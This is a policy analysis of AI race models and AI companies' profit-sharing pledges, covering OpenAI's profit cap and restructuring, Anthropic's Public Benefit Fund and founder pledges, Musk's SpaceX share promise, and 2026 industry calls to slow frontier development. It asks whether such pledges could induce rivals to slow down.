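The result that danger has no effect depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival will deploy an equally risky system, so waiting protects nobody. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the 2025 model covers the choice before the race begins, when a rival's restraint is still possible.

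Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also found that danger can deter states from racing, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, two states either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Four situations can arise, depending on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be and how far apart they are in the race: both pause, both race, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up, or a mutual pause is stable only if each trusts the other to keep it. The outcome also depends on the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where losing the race does a state no harm, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A smaller winner's advantage makes a mutual pause stable at a lower perceived severity of catastrophe.

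A promise to share is meant to have this effect, but its effect is limited by how players perceive the danger. Governments that think a catastrophe unlikely or mild will race even when the winner's advantage is modest. Misjudging the danger can also make firms hurry more. Tan shows that a player who believes its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, and that reason grows with the size of the disaster it fears.

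### Races that unfold over time

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible, and it would end both firms' profits. In the paper, "racing" means that both firms always go at full speed, and "pacing" means that they let safety research keep up.

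In one of their examples, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 as its own capability advances and shrink at a rate of 1 as its rival's does, and safety research moves at half of top speed. If the suitably averaged rate of disaster from racing is below 0.5, permanent pacing cannot sustain itself. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can. Above 1, pacing can sustain itself, but racing at full speed whatever happens cannot.

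In the middle range, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a rate of 0.9, a firm that is slightly ahead gets 0.3396 for every unit of its initial profit if it slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing down earns slightly less because the rival races throughout. Their model doesn't include a pledge, but a promise by both firms to donate a fixed fraction of all profits to causes they don't value would multiply every payoff by the same number and leave their choices unchanged. In this range, a promise is more likely to help if it convinces each firm that the other will slow down too.

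They also considered firms that hide their newest models for a while before deploying them. A firm can then build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing continues only if the delay is short enough.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closer to measuring how much a smaller prize could achieve. In the model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to research that makes AI more capable. Each has a business that a catastrophe would destroy, and they also compete for a prize that an earlier finisher is more likely to win. Gan set the numbers to match a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, labs racing at full speed take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that outperforms top experts in every field, with a 75% chance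 of catastrophe. These inputs are illustrative judgements.

In the baseline, the prize makes up half of what the labs stand to gain, and they put 50% of their computing power into research. If the prize makes up a quarter, they put in 8.4%, and the chance of catastrophe drops to 48.7%. If arriving first brings no advantage, the chance is 12%. Under a common rule that sets one speed for all the labs to maximise their joint payoff, it is 6%.

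The gap between 12% and 6% arises because each lab still counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds to the industry. A promise to share the prize does not correct this undercounting, which matters more when the danger is lower. If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing the advantage of arriving first closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% at a 75% chance.

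Gan did not model pledges, but the formula for the prize's share shows how big one would have to be. To cut the prize from half of the total to a quarter, the winner could split half of the prize equally among the three labs. If it instead donated to causes the labs didn't value, it would have to give away two-thirds. Unlike in the model of Bova and colleagues, such a donation can slow a race between firms that care only about profit, provided they have plenty to lose besides the prize. Their own businesses keep their full value, so a smaller prize is less worth risking them for.

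In an ideal case, sharing knowledge would do more for safety than sharing money. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of the research it added to the common pool. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that in practice labs publish with delays and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals can read published findings.

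Restraint by one lab achieves much less. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

### Rewards for safe play, and how people behave

In another family of models, firms earn a reward for being careful, which is closer to a conditional offer than to a windfall clause. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a game in which two firms choose in each of many rounds whether to follow safety precautions. Firms that ignore them move faster and take a larger share of the market. A careful firm facing a careless one pays for its precautions and gets only a small share, unless the careless firm is caught, in which case the careful firm gets the whole market.

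If carelessness triples a firm's speed, the careful firm gets a quarter of the market. If the careless firm has a 20% chance of being exposed, the careful firm expects 40% of the market, and at a 50% chance it expects 62.5%, before the cost of its precautions. Better inspection can therefore reward care without requiring firms to share the prize. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, studied rewards and penalties in such a race. In their model, firms copy one another's successful strategies rather than calculating the best response in advance. Bova and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that, without policy incentives, firms often ignore safety norms in the hope of beating their rivals. They also thought that a windfall clause could be added to this type of model.

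Researchers have recently had people play simplified races. In the two-player version that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces from earlier work by Domingos and Han, the player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and a tie splits it evenly. Unsafe moves earn more in every round but raise the chance of a setback, which only the winner can suffer. This setback differs from a disaster that hits everyone, because a player who has fallen behind can take risks without consequence unless they put it back in the lead.

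*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the result stated in its title, which supports aiming a promise to share the prize at the firm that is behind. The finding came from an exploratory analysis of a short, stylised race. The three versions of the race differed only in how large the winner's private risk could become. The incentive to outpace the rival stayed the same, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether people would take fewer risks if the loser received part of the prize.

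## What happened to OpenAI's profit cap?

OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019 and replaced the cap with ordinary shares in October 2025. The cap is the fullest real test of a promise to share AI profits, because OpenAI grew from a company of about 100 employees to one worth about $500 billion while the cap was in force. There is no public evidence that it made any rival slow down.

### The promise to stop competing

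OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 Charter, it committed to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

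A windfall clause commits the winner to pay, whereas this promise commits OpenAI to hold back when it is losing, with nothing in return. The promise could make a race safer if the leader believed it, because in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose rival withdraws can take every precaution and still win.

But the wording gives a leader little to rely on. The Charter doesn't name anyone to judge whether a project is safety-conscious or to estimate its chances of success. OpenAI could keep racing because it thought a rival careless, or because it put the rival's chance of success at 45% instead of 55%. A rival level with OpenAI might not meet the condition. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it says policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

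It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The Charter on OpenAI's website still contained it in June 2026, and in 2025 Delaware's attorney general had required the restructured company to use the Charter's principles. But OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safety-conscious rival. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only remedy is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring.

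OpenAI's later statements put more weight on competing. In October 2026, Altman described to staff an option in which the main labs would merge their work in an international consortium, but reportedly also told them that OpenAI could not risk losing ground to competitors, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. The following month, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and wrote that, from a commercial perspective, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has never invoked the promise.

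### How the cap worked

By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, which a nonprofit would struggle to raise. In March of that year, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. The cap applied to both employees and investors, and it limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times their investment.

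TechCrunch gave the example of an investor who puts in $10 million. The cap takes effect only after the investment has returned $1 billion. If it returns $3 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets $2 billion. Unlike the windfall clause, which has rising rates, the cap takes all returns above the limit and none below it.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI explained that it had capped returns so that it would have no incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. It also cited its Charter's promise to assist other organizations instead of racing them.

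The cap can restrain only investors who expect to reach it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose careful development is certain to make the $10 million investment worth $1 billion, while hurried development has an 80% chance of making it worth $5 billion and a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves it worthless. Without a cap, hurrying is worth $4 billion on average, so the investor prefers to hurry. Capping the return at $1 billion reduces that average to $800 million, so the investor prefers care. But if each outcome were worth a tenth as much, hurrying would be worth $400 million on average and care $100 million, and the investor would hurry with or without the cap.

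OpenAI added other protections. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold a financial stake, and members who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors received nothing. But it said in the same announcement that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

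### How the terms changed

The limit of 100 times applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower, since later investors would be taking less risk. Microsoft invested in July 2019 and, according to Fortune (2019), was not part of the first round. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". At a cap of 7 times, an investor who put in $10 million would stop earning at $70 million, so money would start to reach the nonprofit much sooner.

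The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the 100-times cap over time, letting early investors keep more before the nonprofit received anything. Because each cap was a private agreement, outsiders could not work out what the public was owed. The windfall clause was meant to avoid this problem by using a published formula.

Microsoft's agreement had a separate limit, based on technology. In 2019 it became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising pre-AGI technology, and Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any of it. According to the Tech Trenches newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, which cites press reports, a 2023 contract between the companies defined AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. OpenAI was to stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once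 it was judged to have reached AGI.

The companies dropped that condition in April 2026. The payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". In September 2026 Brockman said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", though he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI.

### How the cap ended

OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, a much larger change than the one it made. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, investigated. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, and in OpenAI's case that means all of humanity.

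Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024. By January 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the charity, The Markup reported in *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). Critics petitioned Bonta to intervene. In a May 2025 letter to his office, OpenAI (2025) replied that it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to comply.

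In 2025 OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit would stay in control. In September OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit would also receive shares worth more than $100 billion. California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI on 27 October, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring.

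The attorneys general won concessions on control and safety but allowed OpenAI to remove the profit cap. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the Delaware attorney general's conditions. The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, the nonprofit must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before restricting its own governance rights, and they can go to court over a dispute.

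The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All shareholders now own ordinary stock, with no cap on their returns.

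The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. It pays off if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would take average growth of about 16.6% a year. The higher the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI has described the additional equity only as "significant".

### What the public gave up

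Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate exactly what the nonprofit would have received under the cap, because the investors' individual limits are not public. A simplified comparison still shows how that amount depends on the company's success.

The table assumes that a company's value equals all the money it will ever pay its owners. Under the cap, investors and employees are paid first, up to a fixed total, and the nonprofit gets the rest. The table uses two made-up totals, $250 billion and $1 trillion. For the new structure, it assumes that the Foundation keeps exactly 26%, ignoring the warrant and any dilution from new shares.

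| Value of OpenAI | Foundation's 26% stake | Nonprofit's share if others can earn $250 billion | Nonprofit's share if others can earn $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $26 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $250 billion | $0 |
| $1.4 trillion | $364 billion | $1.15 trillion | $400 billion |
| $5 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $4 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $9 trillion |

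The stake is worth more to the public than the cap if OpenAI does only moderately well, but much less if it does extremely well. The two are worth the same when OpenAI is worth about $340 billion, if the cap lets everyone else earn $250 billion, or about $1.35 trillion, if it lets them earn $1 trillion. The warrant narrows the gap at high values but doesn't close it. If it covers shares equal to a tenth of the company at ten times the 2025 price, it would add a little under $0.5 trillion at a company value of $10 trillion. That would bring the Foundation's total to about $3.1 trillion, about a third of what it would have received under either cap.

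The restructuring therefore exchanged a claim on the returns from an enormous success for a more certain share of the returns from any success. OpenAI gave up much of the first claim when very large returns had begun to look possible. For example, if the first investors bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion, they would have reached a 100-times cap at a valuation of around $300 billion, ignoring dilution. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it removed the cap.

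### OpenAI's reasons and its critics' objections

OpenAI mainly argued that it needed far more money than expected. In a 2025 letter on its structure, it wrote that its founders had not contemplated needing "hundreds of billions of dollars of compute" to train models and serve users. It also argued that a capped-profit structure had made sense when a single AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many strong AGI companies.

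OpenAI also argued that the charity would do better. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and society's resilience to AI. This argument has some force, because OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). Shares can be sold or borrowed against while the company is losing money, but a claim on distant excess profits can't fund much medical research during that time.

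Whether growth will make up for the Foundation's smaller claim depends on how much the cap would have limited the company's growth. At a company value of $1.4 trillion, the Foundation's stake is worth $364 billion. If others could earn only $250 billion under the cap, a capped OpenAI would have had to be worth $614 billion to give the nonprofit the same amount. The new structure would then leave the public better off only if the cap would have reduced OpenAI's value by more than half. If others could earn $1 trillion, the capped company would have had to be worth $1.364 trillion, and even a slight loss of growth under the cap would justify the change.

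The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had made a terrible bargain. By his account, it had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and gave them up for about a quarter of the shares and a warrant of unspecified size. If he is right about the nonprofit's earlier share, the table's $250 billion column is more accurate than its $1 trillion column. He also expected the nonprofit to lose much of its control over the company.

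Others doubted that the nonprofit would use the control it had kept. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critique published about a year after the restructuring, noted that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The other two were the required minimum, which OpenAI had reached in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The report concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

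Critics also pointed to the mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI removed the word "safely" when it restructured. The safety conditions in Delaware remain in force, so directors must still put the mission first on safety questions, but the new wording makes the mission a less specific standard to hold them to.

### What Musk's lawsuit decided

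Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. In May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. The deadlines were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment.

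The jury found that the claims were late, so under the verdict form's instructions it did not consider the main question, whether OpenAI had broken its promises. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, OpenAI's lawyers had argued that no binding agreement required it to remain purely a nonprofit and that building advanced AI required a more commercial structure. No court ruled on either argument.

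The case continued after the verdict with a second phase on competition law. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, Musk and his AI company, xAI, accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of shutting out rivals. Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubts about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, and appointed a mediator in July. Musk had announced he would appeal the first verdict but had not filed a notice of appeal when the commentary appeared.

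### Did the cap ever influence a rival?

The available evidence suggests that OpenAI's profit cap did not slow the AI race, although nobody can observe how the race would have gone without it. While the cap was in force, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023. Neither company is known to have cited the cap as a reason to move more slowly, and no major competitor publicly adopted one.

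The cap's design gave rivals little reason to respond. Profits above the cap were to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, which had no obligation to share them with a company that lost the race. Rivals couldn't calculate how large those profits would be, and the nonprofit would have received them only after OpenAI's investors had collected their maximum returns. The Foundation's new stake does no more for rivals, since the Foundation spends its money on its own causes.

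The race model of Bova and colleagues suggests that even a well-funded promise by one company would have had a small effect. Suppose one of two firms pledges 26% of its prize, matching the Foundation's share, and both firms value the donated money 80% as much as money they keep. In the typical case used earlier, the risk of disaster drops from 22.9% to 20.7%.

Competition seems to have affected OpenAI's promise more than the reverse. The company cited the number of strong rivals as a reason to drop the cap, and its executives testified that it had to change to survive in a fast-moving and expensive industry. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that a promise to share profits could put a company at a disadvantage with investors.

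OpenAI still worries about pressure from investors, which the cap was meant to relieve. In September 2026 Altman postponed its stock market listing until the company could make "confident safety decisions". He argued that going public during a major change in AI capabilities could lead it to put investors' expectations ahead of safety, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*. OpenAI was then seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, and the shares it was selling had no cap on returns.

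## What have AI companies pledged since, and did any pledge ask rivals to hold back?

The largest new pledges came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In October 2026, a month before its shares began trading, it promised 5% of its stock to a fund for the public good. Elon Musk replied by promising a share in SpaceX to every child in America. Neither promise depends on anything a rival does. In September, the heads of several AI companies had agreed that development should slow down, but the steps they discussed did not include sharing money with anyone who slowed.

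### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026, sets out the fund's original terms. If stockholders approved, the fund would start with 5% of the company's shares, and the board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic said it might use the fund for large donations to nonprofits or for payments to "specific populations", and gave AI's harm to workers as an example of a problem the fund could address. It ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

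By the time of the listing, Anthropic had put 846.8 million shares into the fund, according to Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*, a Fortune article based on the company's filings. This suggests that stockholders had approved, though Canelakes does not mention a vote. The shares made up 5% of the company at the end of June, counting options and other rights to stock. The sale of new shares at the listing reduced the fund's stake to about 4.7%. At the 23 November share price of $87.64, the stake was worth about $74 billion.

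TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price of $83, so the board could first add shares at about $124.50, when the company would be worth roughly $2.25 trillion. Anthropic has not confirmed this, but it has promised to publish the thresholds and details of the fund's governance in the coming months.

The way Anthropic counts the increases could matter more than the baseline. Suppose the company grows to ten times its value at listing. If each step requires a 50% rise on the previous step, the company will have passed five steps and the fund could hold 15% of the shares. If each step is worth half the original baseline, it will have passed 18 steps and the fund could hold 41%. In October, the company had not explained how it would calculate the milestones or whether there would be a ceiling, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit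 fund*. The board can also decline to add any shares to the fund.

Even without additions, an equity pledge of this size is more generous than the 2020 windfall clause over a wide range of outcomes. A 5% stake is a claim on 5% of a company's profits at any level, while the clause takes almost nothing until profits reach 1% of GWP. The clause would take more than 5% of a firm's profits only once they passed about 1.3% of GWP, or roughly $1.4 trillion a year if world output were $110 trillion. At profits well above that level, it would take much more.

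### Who controls the fund

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic chose an LLC over a charity because an LLC can switch more easily between kinds of giving. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, said that an LLC doesn't have to give anything away, whereas an American private foundation must give away 5% of its assets each year. He added that Anthropic could take all the money back.

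Under a windfall clause, the company would sign a contract with a separate distributor. Here Anthropic controls the distributor itself, so the people who might benefit have no contract to enforce. The fund also has no say in how the company behaves. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, its shares are Class N stock, which carries no vote on general matters. Anthropic calls the fund roughly analogous to the OpenAI Foundation, but that foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, while Anthropic's directors control the fund.

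Decisions about the fund therefore lead back to Anthropic's seven-member board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and are supposed to be experts in fields such as AI safety and national security. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, which lets them choose the other three directors.

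The trust's majority is weaker than it looks. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust can nominate the seventh director, who could break a tie, only with the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks suited to good corporate governance but doubts that it is suited to AI safety.

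Anthropic also plans to publish a report on its progress towards its public mission, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The report could show whether the fund is paying out. As of late November, the company had set no timetable for spending.

### What the founders and employees promised

Anthropic says about a fifth of its shares will go to public purposes. That figure includes the fund, the founders' pledges, and employees' donations and the company's matching contributions.

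Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. They hold about 1.7 billion shares in almost equal parts, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the listing price, 80% of those shares were worth about $112 billion, more than the fund. But Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

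A founder's holding in Anthropic was worth about $21 billion on 23 November. A founder who gave away the promised 80% would keep about $4.3 billion, and that large sum would still depend on Anthropic's success.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company matches share donations three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion and the company would add about $53 billion. On those figures, longer-serving employees made about two-thirds of the pledges by value.

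Anthropic has set aside more than 550 million shares to match charitable pledges employees made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The company donates the matching shares only if employees follow through. Most of them cannot sell or donate the bulk of their stock until spring 2027. Some of that stock may then stay in donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors recommend grants later and have no annual payout requirement.

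The shares that Anthropic and its people have pledged add up to about 18% of the company as it stood in June, close to the fifth that Anthropic claims. The founders' promises, which they can revoke, account for almost half of those shares. The value of the pledges also depends on the share price. TechCrunch valued the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares at $156 billion, based on a price of $95 a share. Canelakes calculated that the same shares were worth about $144 billion a few days later, when the price was $87.64.

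This dependence on the share price may matter for restraint. If Anthropic paused its most advanced work and its shares fell by a third, the money for good causes would shrink by a third too. The board can also add shares only when the company grows. People who hope to benefit from the fund therefore have some reason to want Anthropic to keep growing.

Some historians and charity leaders doubt that the money will move quickly. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the historian Benjamin Soskis said that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expected AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, noted that spending charitable money well is hard. The philosopher Peter Singer was more hopeful, calling the new wealth a once-in-a-lifetime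 opportunity to reduce extreme poverty.

Anthropic has made smaller gifts from outside the fund. It committed $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI. It also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The last of these is the most likely to affect a competitor, because new rules could bind every developer. The fund cannot use its shares to pay for that kind of campaign.

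### Musk's reply, and some older pledges

Musk, who also runs the AI developer xAI, responded to Anthropic's announcement by recommending that companies give shares directly to the public. He then promised to give "every kid in America" a SpaceX share in 2027. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*, he said this would be "the first of many" but did not explain how the giveaway would work.

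The United States has about 73 million children, and a SpaceX share closed at $147.96 on the day of the promise, so the gift would be worth close to $11 billion. SpaceX's June listing price of $135 valued the company at $1.77 trillion, which implies about 13 billion shares. Musk's promise therefore covers about 0.6% of them, a much smaller proportion than Anthropic's 5%, though each family would know what it was due.

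Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, told Marketplace that Musk might benefit more than the children. She estimated the gift at roughly $10 billion and said that giving it through a charitable vehicle could save him about $7 billion in tax, but that one $150 share would do nothing for a child.

The best-known pledges connected with Google and Meta predate the current competition in AI. Google's 1% pledge dates from around the time it went public. In 2015, Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged 99% of their Facebook shares to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which is also an LLC. These pledges are precedents for Anthropic's form of giving.

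| Pledge | Size | Legal form | Who can withdraw it | Who benefits | Does it depend on a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund (2026) | 846.8 million shares, about $74 billion on 23 November; more if the board agrees | LLC owned by Anthropic | Anthropic | Nonprofits or groups that Anthropic chooses | No |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their shares, about $112 billion at the listing price | Non-binding statements | Each founder | Undecided | No |
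| Anthropic's employees and matching shares | About $23 billion from employees and $53 billion from the company, at $95 a share | Donation programme | Employees, by not donating | Causes that employees choose | No |
| Musk's SpaceX shares (2026) | About 73 million shares, close to $11 billion | Posts on X | Musk | Children in the United States | No |
| Zuckerberg and Chan (2015) | 99% of their Facebook shares, then about $45 billion | LLC | Zuckerberg and Chan | Causes the couple choose | No |
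| Google (2005) | 1% of equity and profits | Division of Google | Google | Google's philanthropic projects | No |

Musk's reply is a rare public example of one AI leader responding to another's sharing pledge. The pledge prompted a second gift and a dispute about the best way to give. Companies can compete to look generous while still competing to build the most capable models.

The gifts also give a rival little reason to hold back. UA.News reports that employees' donations will probably go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. Safety research could make everyone's systems safer, but a rival would benefit whether or not it slowed down.

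In Bova and colleagues' race model, under the same assumptions as for the OpenAI Foundation's stake, a 5% pledge by one of two firms lowers the chance of disaster from 22.9% to 22.5%. A 20% pledge, which Anthropic says it and its people have made, lowers it to 21.2%. Both results assume that rivals believe the whole pledge, including the part that the founders can revoke.

### The September calls to slow down

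Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, five weeks before the company announced its fund. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps on its own.

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that other technology leaders agreed too, and that the debate intensified after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned publicly about unchecked AI development.

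None of the three steps involved sharing profits, and OpenAI received nothing from Anthropic for its promise. Altman said he made the promise because he agreed with the argument, but other motives are plausible. OpenAI would have looked careless if it had refused a safety measure that its main rival had just accepted, and admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than delaying a model. We can't tell from the public record which explanation is right, but none of them depends on OpenAI being offered a share of anything.

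Pledges became harder to match when they involved slowing down. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company will admit evaluators on its own but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does. That condition may be reasonable, since in Gan's model a lab that slowed down alone achieved much less than a common rule for all three labs.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also told investors in its filing that its core plan is to "close the loop", or use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He thought the filing played down the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company preparing to sell shares has reasons to sound like a normal business, so the filing may understate what its leaders would give up. Still, it gives competitors little reason to expect Anthropic to slow down first.

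The money from the listing strengthens that impression. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private share sale. The company plans to use the money for general purposes, including computing power, and has roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. By comparison, the fund held $74 billion in shares and had not yet given any away.

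Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thought Anthropic's trust could hold the company to account on AI safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test of Anthropic's public-benefit structure will come when the public good becomes costly. A long pause would be such a test, because a pause that competitors ignored could cost existing shareholders much more than giving away shares, which costs them a known fraction of the company.

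That autumn, Anthropic had a large block of shares available and was willing to join a slowdown only if others did, but it did not tie the shares to the slowdown. Under the fund's terms, additional shares depend on Anthropic's own value and its board's judgement, not on competitors' behaviour. Altman's call in April to share the technology broadly had come closer to such a link, but he didn't make access conditional on restraint.

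In a linked offer, Anthropic might have promised the next 2% of its shares to developers that accepted a common limit on speed. At a company value of $2.25 trillion, those shares would be worth about $45 billion. That is a large sum for a charity, but it is about 3% of the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, and probably too little by itself to persuade OpenAI to wait.

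## Would a stake in the winner persuade a rival better than a gift to charity?

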